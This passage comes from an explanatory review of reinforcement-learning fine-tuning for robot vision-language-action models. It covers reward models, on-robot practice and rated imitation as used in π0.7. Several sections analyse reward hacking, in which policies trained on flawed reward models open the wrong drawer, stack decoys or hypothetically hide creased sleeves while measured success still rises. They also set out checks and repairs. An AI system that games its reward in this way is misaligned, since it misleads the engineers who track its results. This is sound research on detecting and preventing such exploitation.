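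The policy tries several action chunks from the same starting image, and each chunk's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. The policy uses flow matching, which doesn't directly give a chunk's probability. An added network therefore sets a small amount of randomness at each of the ten steps from noise to action, which makes the probabilities easy to calculate. Training updates the whole VLA.

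After 400 training steps, the average success rate on LIBERO rose from 86.6 to 91.1 per cent. In tests with the objects moved by up to 5 cm, it rose from 48.0 to 52.5 per cent. The paper contrasts the 400 steps with the baseline's 150,000 steps of ordinary training, but the 400 were additional to those and don't include training the video model.

The highest possible reward is zero, which the policy gets by producing the same images as the demonstrator. A policy that pushed a can would score badly even if the can ended up in the right place, because the arm and the can would look different from the demonstration along the way. The reward therefore prevents pushcut, whether or not pushing would have been better. Li, Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the demonstrations still limits the policy.

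The method improves on behaviour cloning in one respect, because it scores the consequences of an action. An error that tips the cup off the saucer changes every image that follows, so it lowers the reward far more than an equal error in open air. Success rose by only 1.1 points when the reward was instead based on the distance between the policy's actions and the demonstrator's. However, the video model has to predict the cup's fall correctly, and such models tend to be weakest at predicting contact.

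### Short practice on real robots

Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (March 2026) describes RL Token, a method for the part of a task that needs the most precision, such as lining up a screwdriver with a tiny screw. The VLA handles the rest of the task as before.

Updating billions of weights after each attempt would be slow. The company therefore trains the VLA to compress its internal processing of the scene into one short summary, the RL token, and then freezes it. Two small networks use this summary:

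- The critic predicts the total future reward if the robot carries out a given action chunk.
- The actor receives the VLA's proposed chunk and outputs an adjusted one. Training favours chunks that the critic rates highly but penalises large departures from the VLA's proposal.

The actor could learn to copy the proposal, so the team leaves it out of some training examples. The networks are small enough to train on the robot itself, with hundreds of updates a second, and an operator can step in with corrections.

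Physical Intelligence tested RL Token on its own robots with a screwdriver, a zip tie, an Ethernet cable and a power cord. It says the most precise stages became up to three times as fast. Training for the Ethernet cable took two hours, including 15 minutes of robot data, with the rest spent on resetting the scene and other overhead. After training, the median attempt took 66 steps, compared with 146 for teleoperated demonstrations and 228 for the original VLA. Half of the attempts were faster than any demonstration, which a policy that only copied the demonstrations could not have achieved. The announcement reports throughput rather than success rates, so it doesn't show how much the failure rate fell.

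*EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford project, also trains a small network, called the "edit policy", to adjust the VLA's actions, but it doesn't freeze the VLA. The reward trains the edit policy and the critic, while the VLA keeps learning through its usual imitation loss, so no reward signal has to pass through the large model.

At each decision, π0.5 proposes several chunks $a_1,\ldots,a_N$. The edit policy adds a small change $\hat a_i$ to each, within fixed limits, and the robot carries out whichever original or edited chunk the critic rates highest:

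$$a^*=\arg\max_{a\in\{a_1,\,a_1+\hat a_1,\ldots,\,a_N,\,a_N+\hat a_N\}}Q(o,a)$$

where $Q(o,a)$ is the critic's prediction for chunk $a$ given observation $o$. For example, if the VLA's best proposal for inserting a flower has a predicted value of 0.60, and moving the stem 2 mm to the left raises that to 0.75, the robot makes the adjusted movement. Training then compares the prediction with what followed.

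The team tested eight tasks, such as flipping a plastic egg and potting a pool ball. It wrote a program to detect success in each, and an operator corrected the robot less and less as training went on. The starting policies, fine-tuned on demonstrations, succeeded in an average of 20.5 out of 30 attempts. After an average of 19.1 minutes of robot data, all eight policies succeeded in 30 out of 30, as judged by a person. HG-DAgger, which only imitates corrections, averaged 22.1, and training with it lowered successes on the pool shot from 23 to 14.

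After thirty successes in a row, the true failure rate on any one task could still be as high as about 10 per cent. Across all 240 attempts, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 1.3 per cent for the average failure rate. This result is much better than those of the other methods, though the team tested only the range of starting positions it chose.

Dong and colleagues also compared EXPO-FT with two other ways of using rewards on four of the tasks:

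- HIL-SERL, which trains a policy from scratch with human corrections, averaged 5.5 out of 30. It never picked up the cube with the standard amount of practice, but reached 27 out of 30 with more.
- DSRL leaves the VLA's weights alone and learns which starting noise to feed into its flow matching. It averaged 19 out of 30. In the earlier example of the vase, DSRL could learn to pick noise that sends the gripper to the right, but it couldn't find a route over the top that the VLA never takes.

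### Should robots practise in simulation or in the real world?

In his late-2026 essay *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, robotics researcher Kyle Vedder predicts that robot models will follow the path of language models, which began by imitating text and now, he says, use most of their training compute for reinforcement learning. He expects robots to practise in conventional physics simulators built from real scenes, then return to the real world. His main reason is that robot models are still unreliable, and people can't keep correcting them by hand for every new task.

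Physical Intelligence built both RECAP and RL Token around experience on real robots. The company argues in its RL Token announcement that robots should learn on the job, and that the hardest moments involve contact where errors of less than a millimetre matter. It doesn't argue against simulation, but those are also the moments that simulators reproduce least well.

The SimpleVLA-RL results give some support to each side. Li, Zuo and colleagues tested their simulator-trained policies on real robots, with 50 attempts at each of four tasks and no real-world training data. Practice in simulation raised the average success rate from 17.5 to 38.5 per cent, so some of what the policies learned carried over. But how much carried over varied greatly by task. Success at stacking bowls was 76 per cent in simulation and 70 per cent on the real robot, while success at placing an empty cup fell from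 94 to 10 per cent.

This doesn't directly test Vedder's proposal, because the simulated scenes were not copies of the real ones. Matching the real scenes more closely might help, as it did in SIMPLER, but someone has to build the copies.

The time and labor needed for real practice grow with the number of tasks. EXPO-FT still needs people to reset the scene between many attempts. If every skill took two hours, as the Ethernet cable did, a thousand skills would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. Two hours is little for a company that needs one robot to plug in one cable, but Vedder's objection is stronger for a household robot, which may need thousands of skills.

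EXPO-FT's perfect scores are the best evidence so far for practice on a real robot, but its tasks and starting models differ from those in SimpleVLA-RL. To settle whether simulated or real practice works better, a team would have to train two copies of the same model on the same task, one in simulation and one on the real robot, and then test both on the real robot. Building the simulation would have to take as many hours of human work as supervising the real practice.

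## Who or what gives the reward now, and can a policy exploit it?

When a robot practises a task, someone or something has to score its attempts. A simulator can do this automatically. For a real robot, the score usually comes from a person, a program or classifier built for one task, or a general reward model, which takes a video and an instruction and estimates how well the robot did.

### What each source of reward costs

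The time needed for human labeling grows with the number of attempts. Physical Intelligence's raters had 600 episodes to label in each round of the T-shirt collar test. Simulated practice needs far more. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 5,040 episodes for each training run, which would take a person 42 hours to label at half a minute per episode.

A program that detects success takes little compute to run, but somebody has to write one for every task, as Dong and colleagues did for their eight tasks. A team can instead train a small classifier on labelled episodes. Luo and colleagues used 384 labels for a drawer-opening task, and either 456 or 2,536 for stacking cubes. Their simulator supplied the labels, but on a real robot a person would have to label new episodes for each task.

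Asking an existing vision-language model whether a video shows a success takes less work, but the answers can be poor. When Gumbsch and colleagues tried this on a can-moving task, the model wrongly labelled 26.1 per cent of the clips of unfinished attempts as successes. On a nut-assembly task, a policy trained on such answers collected more and more reward without completing the task.

Their remedy was to have a second model rewrite the instruction until the answers agreed better with a few labelled demonstrations. With three demonstrations of the can task, the false successes disappeared, but the model then missed 31.2 per cent of the true ones. Both results were measured on the same demonstrations that guided the rewriting. In a test where a real robot put a lid on a pot, a policy trained with the rewritten instruction did about as well as one trained with a hand-written success test.

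### How RoboReward and Robometer learn to score

General reward models are vision-language models trained further on scored robot videos. Most robot datasets contain few failures, so the main difficulty is finding examples of bad attempts.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) turned videos of successes into examples of failure by changing the instruction and keeping the video the same. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows partial success if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and no success if it is to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short and added RoboArena episodes that people had scored.

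This gave about 45,000 training examples, each with a score from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). The team chose a five-point scale after tests in simulation, where policies trained on learned progress scores improved nearly as fast as those trained on the true reward, while policies trained on a learned success-or-failure score did much worse. Without the made-up failures, the average error of the smaller of the two RoboReward models rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

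*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on over a million episodes from 21 types of robot, including many failures that nobody had scored. For a successful demonstration with $T$ frames, the model learns to give frame $t$ a progress of $t/T$. This needs no human labels, but it counts a pause as progress. It also doesn't work for failures, since a robot may get most of the way and then drop the object.

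Robometer therefore also learns to pick the better of two videos, and to predict whether the task is complete at each frame. Its training loss is

$$L=L_{\text{progress}}+L_{\text{preference}}+L_{\text{success}}$$

The pairs of videos come from three sources:

- a better and a worse attempt at the same instruction
- two videos of different tasks, where the one that matches the instruction wins and the other gets a progress of zero
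- a demonstration and an altered copy in which part of the video runs backwards, as if the robot had undone its work.

The team tested how well the scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. A perfect ranking would score 1 and a reversed one −1. A model trained only on progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding the unscored failures raised it to 0.64. The larger RoboReward model scored 0.47.

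*Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also measures progress by elapsed time, divided into 11 levels. On held-out videos, the model predicted the exact level only 13.9 per cent of the time, up from 13.1 per cent before training, though it was more often within two levels. Even this rough signal improved imitation-trained policies when the team fine-tuned them with PPO in simulation.

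### Can a reward model replace a person?

Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on a benchmark they built from 2,831 episodes whose scores people had checked. The larger RoboReward model, with eight billion parameters, had the lowest average error, at 0.67 points. GPT-5 mini was close behind with 0.69, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained for robotics, had 0.91. The comparison doesn't include the general-purpose models released during 2026. Accuracy varied widely between datasets, and the best model's error was 1.39 on one collection from a two-armed robot.

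The team then used the scores to train a real robot arm on two tasks. The starting policy had learned from the Bridge demonstrations, and the team improved it with DSRL, which adjusts only the policy's starting noise. The success rates over 20 trials, in per cent, were:

| Source of reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5 | 10 |
| Person | 75 | 90 |
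| RoboReward, eight billion parameters | 50 | 80 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10 | 45 |

RoboReward clearly helped on both tasks. It trailed human rewards by 25 points on the first task, but the size of that gap is uncertain because there were so few trials (the margin of error is about 29 points). Each training run lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 per episode, so a person giving the rewards had to judge at least 86 episodes. That is manageable for one task, but the work a reward model saves becomes important when a robot has to practise hundreds of tasks.

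Liang and colleagues ran a similar test with π0 as the starting policy. With Robometer's rewards, the policy's success rate on a pick-and-place task rose from 20 to 85 per cent within 45 minutes, and people only had to reset the scene. With RoboReward, it reached 55 per cent. RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot had picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. The comparison used the smaller RoboReward model, which is less accurate than the larger one on its creators' benchmark.

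### The middle drawer and the upper drawer

In October 2026, Luo and colleagues reported that Robometer had not solved the problem of wrong objects, although it had seemed to, at least for a robot told to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 2 cm further and didn't open the middle one far enough.

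The policy was a diffusion model trained on demonstrations of this one task. The team fine-tuned it in simulation with PPO, using Robometer's estimate that the task was complete at the end of each episode as the reward. For comparison, they trained other copies on the simulator's own measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. They then ran some of the trained policies on a real arm, with a matching cabinet and no further training. The rates, in per cent, were:

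| Reward used in fine-tuning | Success, simulator | Wrong drawer, simulator | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| True drawer opening | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |

In simulation, fine-tuning with Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 points and the rate of wrong-drawer openings by 10.9 points. Training on the true measurement raised success without clearly changing the wrong-drawer rate. On the real arm, where each rate comes from 120 trials, the policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer more often than the right one. The wrong-drawer rates under the two rewards differed by 14.2 points, which is unlikely to be chance, though the difference could be as small as 4 points.

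In simulation, the larger RoboReward model also raised both rates, success by 5.9 points and wrong-drawer openings by 11.6 points. The reward that Liang and colleagues recommend for practice had the same effect. It combines a penalty for each step with Robometer's progress estimate, and it ends the episode when the estimated chance of success passes 0.6. In a related set of drawer episodes, 89 per cent of wrong-drawer openings passed that threshold, compared with 73 per cent of successes.

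In the early cases of reward hacking, the robot collected reward without doing the task. Here, however, the success rate rose, so an engineer who tracked only that number would have thought training was working.

### Why did the accuracy check miss it?

Before using a reward model, engineers usually check whether it scores successes above failures. A standard measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Robometer did well on this measure, with an AUROC of 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts.

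But between successes and wrong-drawer openings it was only .539. The overall figure hides this because it is an average over all the failures:

$$A_{\text{all}}=\lambda A_{\text{wrong}}+(1-\lambda)A_{\text{other}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer, which was 72 of 424, or 0.17. In the other 352 failures, the robot mostly achieved little, and Robometer easily separated these from successes, with an AUROC of 0.914. The average is therefore $0.17\times0.539+0.83\times0.914=0.850$.

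Luo and colleagues also rescored stored episodes with different instructions. With the instruction "pick up the cup", every score fell almost to zero. With an instruction to open the top drawer, episodes in which the robot had opened the middle drawer still scored higher (0.75) than those in which it had opened the top one (0.60). Robometer's score therefore depended on the type of action but hardly on which drawer the instruction named.

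Robometer's training included videos paired with the wrong instruction. But two tasks picked from a million episodes usually differ in many ways, so a model can tell them apart without learning to distinguish one drawer from another. Luo and colleagues recommend adding videos of the same action on a different object in the same scene.

### Which outcomes become more common?

Suppose fine-tuning maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best policy then multiplies the probability of each episode by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If every episode with outcome $c$ has the same score $s_c$, the new probability of that outcome is

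$$p_{\text{new}}(c)=\frac{p_{\text{old}}(c)\,e^{s_c/\beta}}{\sum_k p_{\text{old}}(k)\,e^{s_k/\beta}}$$

A small $\beta$ means a weak penalty and a large change. As an invented example close to the drawer task, take $\beta=0.4$ and these scores:

| Outcome | Before | Score | $e^{\text{score}/0.4}$ | Before × factor | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.6 | 4.48 | 0.762 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.6 | 4.48 | 0.627 | 25% |
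| Other failure | 69% | 0.2 | 1.65 | 1.138 | 45% |

Successes and wrong-drawer openings both become more common, and other failures become less common. If wrong-drawer openings had scored 0.2 instead, successes would have risen to 36 per cent and wrong-drawer openings would have fallen to 11 per cent.

Under light optimisation, an outcome becomes more common whenever its average score is above the average for all attempts, even if successful attempts score higher. In the real experiment, wrong-drawer openings scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.64 for successes and 0.32 for all attempts.

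If success and opening the wrong drawer score equally, stronger optimisation would eventually remove the other failures and leave 55 per cent successes and 45 per cent wrong-drawer openings. If opening the wrong drawer scores even slightly higher, it eventually replaces success. This happened in another of the team's experiments, in which training could only choose among 24 fixed noise inputs to an unchanged policy. In one run, wrong-drawer openings rose from 8 to 54 out of 64, while successes fell from 12 to 4.

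Real fine-tuning doesn't follow the formula exactly, because it can also produce behaviour that the starting policy never showed. The formula predicts the direction of a change better than its size. From the starting policy's scores and the overall gain in reward, it predicted that wrong-drawer openings would rise by 7.2 points with Robometer, but they rose by an average of 10.2 points over eight runs.

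The team tested this on a second task, stacking a bright red cube on a block beside a similar decoy. The starting policy tended to choose a cube by its position, because half of its demonstrations stacked the decoy. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks when the cube came from one of the two positions. Before training, the team predicted that decoy stacks would increase in the one arrangement of three that put the decoy in the favoured position. They rose from 20 to 69 per cent of attempts in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two.

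### A check before training, and a repair

The formula suggests a check that requires only the starting policy. The team runs that policy 120 to 512 times, labels the outcomes and compares their average scores. On the drawer task, the check gives a warning if wrong-drawer openings score above the average for all attempts. On the stacking task, where a decoy stack mainly replaces a correct one, it gives a warning if decoy stacks score above correct stacks. The check was right in all nine of the team's studies. However, the studies cover only two tasks, and the team made two of the nine predictions after training.

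Someone has to think of a wrong outcome before they can label it. The drawer check would not detect that a robot had damaged the runners by opening the right drawer too hard, unless someone had made that a separate category.

When the check gives a warning, a team can use labels to change the reward. Training a second starting policy with the small drawer classifier as the reward raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-drawer openings. Multiplying the classifier's score by Robometer's gave no better results than using the classifier alone.

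Luo and colleagues also propose a fix that needs no labels. After each simulated episode, a program resets every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, re-renders the images and scores them with Robometer. If the robot pulled only the upper drawer, the new images show almost no change. The average score for wrong-drawer openings fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the overall average of 0.27.

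In simulation, training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer openings by only 1.9 points, about the same as training on the true measurement. On the real arm, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of trials. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, decoy stacks disappeared and success rose from 19 to 82 per cent.

The repair works only where a program can move the objects and redraw the scene, so a team can't use it for practice on a real robot. It also requires a list of the objects named in the instruction, which is easy to write for "open the middle drawer" but not for "tidy the kitchen".

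The repair can also hide damage. If the robot knocks over a glass while opening the drawer, the program stands the glass up again before Robometer scores the episode. A stricter rule gave no reward if any unnamed object moved more than 1 mm. On the drawer task, 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had nudged another drawer at least that far, and training with this rule cut the success rate from 17 to 5 per cent.

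### The same video with a reworded instruction

A reward model's score can also depend on the wording of the task. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (September 2026) tested this in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* with 2,390 robot episodes and 21,673 reworded instructions. The rewordings used synonyms, changed the sentence structure, or described the end state instead of the action. In one example, a model gave the same video a 1 for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and a 5 for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

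The team counted how often a video scored 1 or 2 with one wording and 4 or 5 with another. When the rewordings switched between actions and end states, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did this on 61 per cent of videos, GPT-5.1 on 30 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 16 per cent. The two RoboReward models did better, at 9 and 11 per cent, but they had an advantage because the videos came from a benchmark that their creators had built. The study did not include Robometer.

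Neither larger models nor models that reasoned before answering were more consistent. Adding a training penalty for inconsistent scores reduced the share of videos scored inconsistently from 20 to 6 per cent in one small model. But Jeung and colleagues compared the penalised model with the same model before any reward training, so ordinary training on scored videos may explain part of the gain.

When choosing the best of 20 episodes, less consistent models generally chose worse ones. The team didn't train any policies on the scores. If a training run uses one fixed wording, a bad choice of words could lead the model to reward the same false success every time, and the engineer might not notice without trying other wordings.

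### Does staying close to the demonstrations limit exploitation?

Starting from imitation and penalising large changes protects against some exploits. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the exponential formula can't make any outcome more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as before. With $\beta=0.4$, the limit is about 12, so an exploit that occurs once in 10,000 attempts could come to occur at most about 12 times. Like the quantilizer's guarantee, this makes training unlikely to settle on a bizarre trick that the starting policy almost never performs. Methods without such a penalty, like the one that produced pushcut, lack this protection.

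The limit does little to prevent mistakes that are already common. A mistake made in 14 per cent of attempts can reach 25 per cent without even doubling. Stopping early doesn't help much either, because it also gives up most of the gain in success. From the second starting policy, a quarter of the usual training with Robometer raised wrong-drawer openings by 0.7 points and success by 1.1, while the full training raised them by 3.8 and 8.4. Policies trained on the drawer classifier moved slightly further from the starting policy without opening the wrong drawer more often, so what the reward favoured mattered more than how much the policy changed.

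Freezing the policy's weights didn't prevent the problem. In the run where the policy opened the wrong drawer 54 times out of 64, training changed only the noise. Gumbsch and colleagues likewise found that false successes limited a method that starts from an imitation-trained policy and keeps using that policy's suggestions during practice.

Imitation may even produce the mistakes that these reward models are worst at detecting. A policy that reaches for the usual Coke can instead of the spoon smoothly completes an action on the wrong object, much like one that opens the upper drawer.

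It is unclear how often this happens when a VLA is fine-tuned, because Luo and colleagues used small policies built for single tasks. A VLA that follows instructions well would already open the wrong drawer less often, so fine-tuning would have less to amplify. In the π0 test by Liang and colleagues, practice with Robometer taught the policy to avoid moving the wrong object. The policy finally succeeded in 85 per cent of trials, so at most 15 per cent could have ended with the wrong object. But the test had only 20 trials and used a different task, and those objects may have been easier for Robometer to tell apart than two drawers in the same cabinet.

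## Can a model learn from rated experience by imitation alone?

Reinforcement learning can make a robot do more of whatever its reward model overrates, such as opening the wrong drawer. A more cautious option is to keep the imitation loss and use ratings only to guide what the policy copies. A team can drop the failed episodes, or keep every episode and give the policy each one's rating as an input. Physical Intelligence used ratings this way for π0.7, its model from April 2026.

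### Copying only the successes

The simplest method is to train the policy on successful episodes and ignore the rest. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, works out what this achieves if the new policy copies the successes perfectly. Let $\pi_0(a\mid s)$ be the probability that the old policy takes action $a$ in situation $s$. $Q(s,a)$ is the chance of eventually succeeding after that action, and $V(s)$ is the chance of succeeding from that situation on average. By the same Bayes' rule calculation as for RECAP, the new policy is

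$$\pi_+(a\mid s)=\pi_0(a\mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

Suppose a robot grips a cup firmly in half of its attempts and loosely in the other half. It succeeds 90 per cent of the time with a firm grip and 30 per cent with a loose one, or 60 per cent overall. Firm grips make up 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 75 per cent of the successes, so a new policy trained to imitate only the successes grips firmly 75 per cent of the time. Its success rate also happens to be 75 per cent.

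The gain from copying successes depends on how much the choice of action affects success. In Russo's example, two options succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time, and copying the successes raises the overall rate from 50 to 50.005 per cent, only 1 per cent of the possible improvement. He proves that an exact copy never lowers the success rate, and that when the method fails, it hardly changes the policy. A real policy learned from limited data isn't an exact copy, so its success rate can still fall.

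Dropping failures also throws away useful behaviour. Mei, He and colleagues (2026), in *Potential-Guided Flow Matching for Vision-Language-Action Policy Improvement*, measured this on five long simulated tasks. For each task, they fine-tuned π0.5 on 200 expert demonstrations and 100 of the robot's own rollouts, then tested it 100 times. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Task | Copy all episodes | Copy successes only | ForesightFlow |
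|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on a radio | 42 | 44 | 51 |
| Pick up trash | 35 | 30 | 38 |
| Spray fruit trees | 0 | 14 | 20 |
| Cook hot dogs | 65 | 46 | 59 |
| Wash a baseball cap | 13 | 24 | 30 |
| Average | 31.0 | 31.6 | 39.6 |

Dropping the failures clearly helped with spraying trees and clearly hurt with cooking hot dogs, so on average it made almost no difference.

Mei and colleagues developed ForesightFlow to learn from the useful parts of failed episodes. People label each stage of an episode as completed or not, and training gives more weight to actions from completed stages, especially where the model expected failure. The model also learns to predict how promising each action chunk is, and the robot carries out the most promising of five proposed chunks. Choosing between proposals accounted for five of the eight percentage points that ForesightFlow gained over copying only successful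 episodes. With a single proposal, its average success rate was 34.6 per cent. On five real-robot tasks, ForesightFlow succeeded 35.4 per cent of the time on average, compared with 24.6 per cent for copying only successful episodes.

### Asking for a high score

A policy can also learn from every episode if each one is labeled with its outcome. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) explains that actions with mediocre results are perfect demonstrations of how to get a mediocre result. The policy is therefore trained with the episode's return as an extra input, and an engineer sets that input to a high value when the robot runs.

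Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning proposed the same idea in 2019, and Decision Transformer made it popular in 2021. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) noted that none of the earlier work had analysed how the approach could fail. The positive and negative labels in RECAP are a later version of the idea.

One problem is that a policy can learn to imitate actions that succeeded only by luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) describes a gambling game in which one action always earns 1 and the others earn random amounts. Among the recorded plays that earned exactly 1, two thirds used the safe action and one third were gambles. A policy trained on the recorded plays and conditioned on a return of 1 will therefore gamble a third of the time, even with unlimited data, although the safe action would earn 1 every time.

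The same could happen to a robot that puts spoons in a tray. Suppose dropping a spoon from above takes two seconds and works 30 per cent of the time, depending on a bounce the robot can't control, while placing it takes five seconds and always works. If an engineer asks for success in two seconds, the policy will always drop the spoon, because every two-second success in the data is a drop, and it will fail 70 per cent of the time.

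Raising the reward threshold for imitation can help up to a point. Russo considers 100 options, of which 99 have an average reward of 0.5 but often give rewards close to 0 or 1. The remaining option reliably gives about 0.9. If the policy copies only choices with rewards above 0.8, the reliable option qualifies 92 per cent of the time and a typical volatile one about 30 per cent. With a threshold of 0.99, those figures fall to 1.5 and 6 per cent, so the policy picks the best option less often than it did before.

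*Dichotomy of Control* (2022) mentions a remedy that groups the recorded episodes and conditions the policy on each group's average return. If all the spoon drops were in one group, their average would show that they usually fail. The paper also notes that conditioning on returns is most popular where actions have predictable results and the data are close to expert quality. When robots handle loose objects, the results are often unpredictable.

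Return conditioning also can't combine the best parts of different episodes. Suppose one recording has an excellent grasp and a clumsy placement, and another has the reverse. The ideal policy would use the good half of each, but no recorded episode has a return that high. According to *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025), the requested return has to be achievable in the data, and the policy then does no better than the best recorded episode. Rating shorter stretches, as RECAP and ForesightFlow do, makes it easier to keep the good half of an episode.

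### What π0.7 is told about each episode

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a model with about five billion parameters. It learns with the usual imitation loss, but its prompt holds much more than an instruction. Besides the task and the current subtask, such as "pick up the peeler", the prompt can contain:

- **Speed:** the length of the whole episode, rounded to the nearest 500 steps. On most of the company's robots, 500 steps take ten seconds.
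- **Quality:** a person's score for the episode, from 1 to 5.
- **Mistakes:** whether a person marked an error in this part of the episode, such as a missed grasp.
- **Subgoal images:** pictures of what the cameras should show a few seconds later or at the end of the subtask.

Training leaves out the speed, quality and mistake labels together in 15 per cent of examples, so the model can also work without them. Only a quarter of the examples include subgoal images.

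These labels let the team use data that would normally harm an imitation-trained policy. Besides good demonstrations, the team trained π0.7 on failed and clumsy ones, operators' corrections, rollouts from tests of earlier models, and episodes from π\*0.6's reinforcement learning.

When π0.7 controls a robot, the prompt always specifies a quality of 5 and no mistakes. The requested length is the 15th percentile of recorded episodes for the task. If the team uses subgoal images, a separate 14-billion-parameter image model generates new ones at least every four seconds.

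For difficult tasks, the team also amplifies the effect of the labels, as RECAP can. In the earlier portafilter example, the paper's formula and settings would raise the share of straight grips from 63 per cent with a plain request to between 91 and 97 per cent.

### How π0.7 compares with the specialists

Physical Intelligence had used RECAP to train separate versions of π\*0.6 for laundry, espresso and boxes. Ai and colleagues compared these specialists with a single π0.7 model that had no extra training for any of the tasks. π0.7 had similar success rates, and it finished more boxes and more items of varied laundry per hour. On other tasks, such as peeling vegetables and making a peanut butter sandwich, it came close to specialists trained by imitation. Ai and colleagues report that success rates on familiar tasks are often above 90 per cent.

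To find out why, the team trained one version of π0.7 without the speed, quality and mistake labels, and another without any rollouts from earlier policies. The full model did significantly better than both on all four tasks, which involved laundry, espresso and boxes, particularly in successes per hour.

In a further experiment, the team ranked human demonstrations of folding T-shirts and shorts by quality and speed. It then trained models on the best 30, 50 or 80 per cent, or on all of them, with and without the labels. When the models were trained with labels, performance kept improving as the team added lower-ranked demonstrations, but without labels more data could make the model worse.

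This is good evidence that labels make poor demonstrations useful, though it comes from the company's own tests. Labeling demonstrations is also an alternative to discarding them, which Agia and colleagues found helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

π0.7 imitated robots that had learned from rewards, not only people, so the comparison with the specialists doesn't show that imitating people is enough. Ai and colleagues call this distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce what another can do. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), also credits experience generated during RECAP training for the model's speed and success rate.

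The version trained without rollouts comes closest to testing what rated human data can achieve, and it did worse. But the team removed every rollout, including those from policies trained only by imitation. It would have to remove only the rollouts from policies trained with rewards to measure how much reinforcement learning contributed.

### What if the prompt asks for something new?

Ai and colleagues tested several requests that went beyond the training data. In the data for clearing tables, trash always went in the trash bin and dishes in the dish bin. When told to do the opposite, π0.7 did much better than the company's earlier models. It could also move food from a microwave to a fridge after training only on the reverse task, but only with the generated subgoal images.

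The model also folded shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, although its laundry data came from other robots. It succeeded 80 per cent of the time, about the same as ten experienced operators trying the task on those arms for the first time (80.6 per cent). Success rates were generally between 60 and 80 per cent for new tasks and new pairings of task and robot.

It is hard to say how new these tasks were. Physical Intelligence reports that π0.7 did only part of the task when told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, but did much better when a person gave it step-by-step instructions. The company found two training episodes of a robot closing an air fryer, as well as related data in DROID. The Decoder noted that the DROID video shows an arm opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside, which is very close to the supposedly new task.

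The tests changed the task, the scene or the robot, but the model was never asked for a combination of speed and quality that was missing from the data. Suppose 15 per cent of the episodes for a task are short and 20 per cent have a quality of 5, but none are both. If asked for both, the model might combine what it learned from the fast episodes and the good ones, or it might rush and make mistakes. Ai and colleagues note that faster episodes are often better, so fast, high-quality examples are probably common for many tasks. Where they are rare, some may have succeeded by luck, as when the spoon bounced into the tray.

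### Does a rating still act as a reward?

People still have to decide what quality means. If raters rate a shirt 5 for looking neat from above, the policy learns to associate 5 with whatever actions produced that look. The labels give users some control that RECAP's fixed reward doesn't. Someone who wants a robot to be careful with china could request a longer episode without retraining the model. But this would help only if the slow episodes in the data were careful, and many were probably slow because the operator made mistakes.

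A rating has less power to distort behaviour than a reward that training maximises, because the policy can only ask for the best score in the data. Suppose the robot hides a creased sleeve under the shirt in 1 per cent of episodes, and these always get a 5. Ordinary folding gets a 5 in a quarter of episodes. A policy that perfectly imitates the episodes rated 5 will hide the sleeve in

$$\frac{0.01\times1}{0.01\times1+0.99\times0.25}\approx3.9\text{ per cent}$$

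of its own episodes. That is about 3.9 times as often as before, the most that the quantilizer's limit allows here.

Exaggerating the labels weakens this protection. If the choice between hiding the sleeve and folding it properly were a single decision, the settings reported for π0.7 would raise the rate of hiding it to between 20 and 46 per cent. Training would still not encourage the policy to produce a trick that nobody had recorded.

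Repetition also weakens the cautious effect of rated imitation. If people rate the new policy's episodes by the same standard and train the next policy on those rated 5, the sleeve trick reaches 14 per cent after two rounds, 39 per cent after three and 72 per cent after four. Russo proves that if a team collects new episodes after every small update, imitating the successes changes the policy in the same direction as REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.
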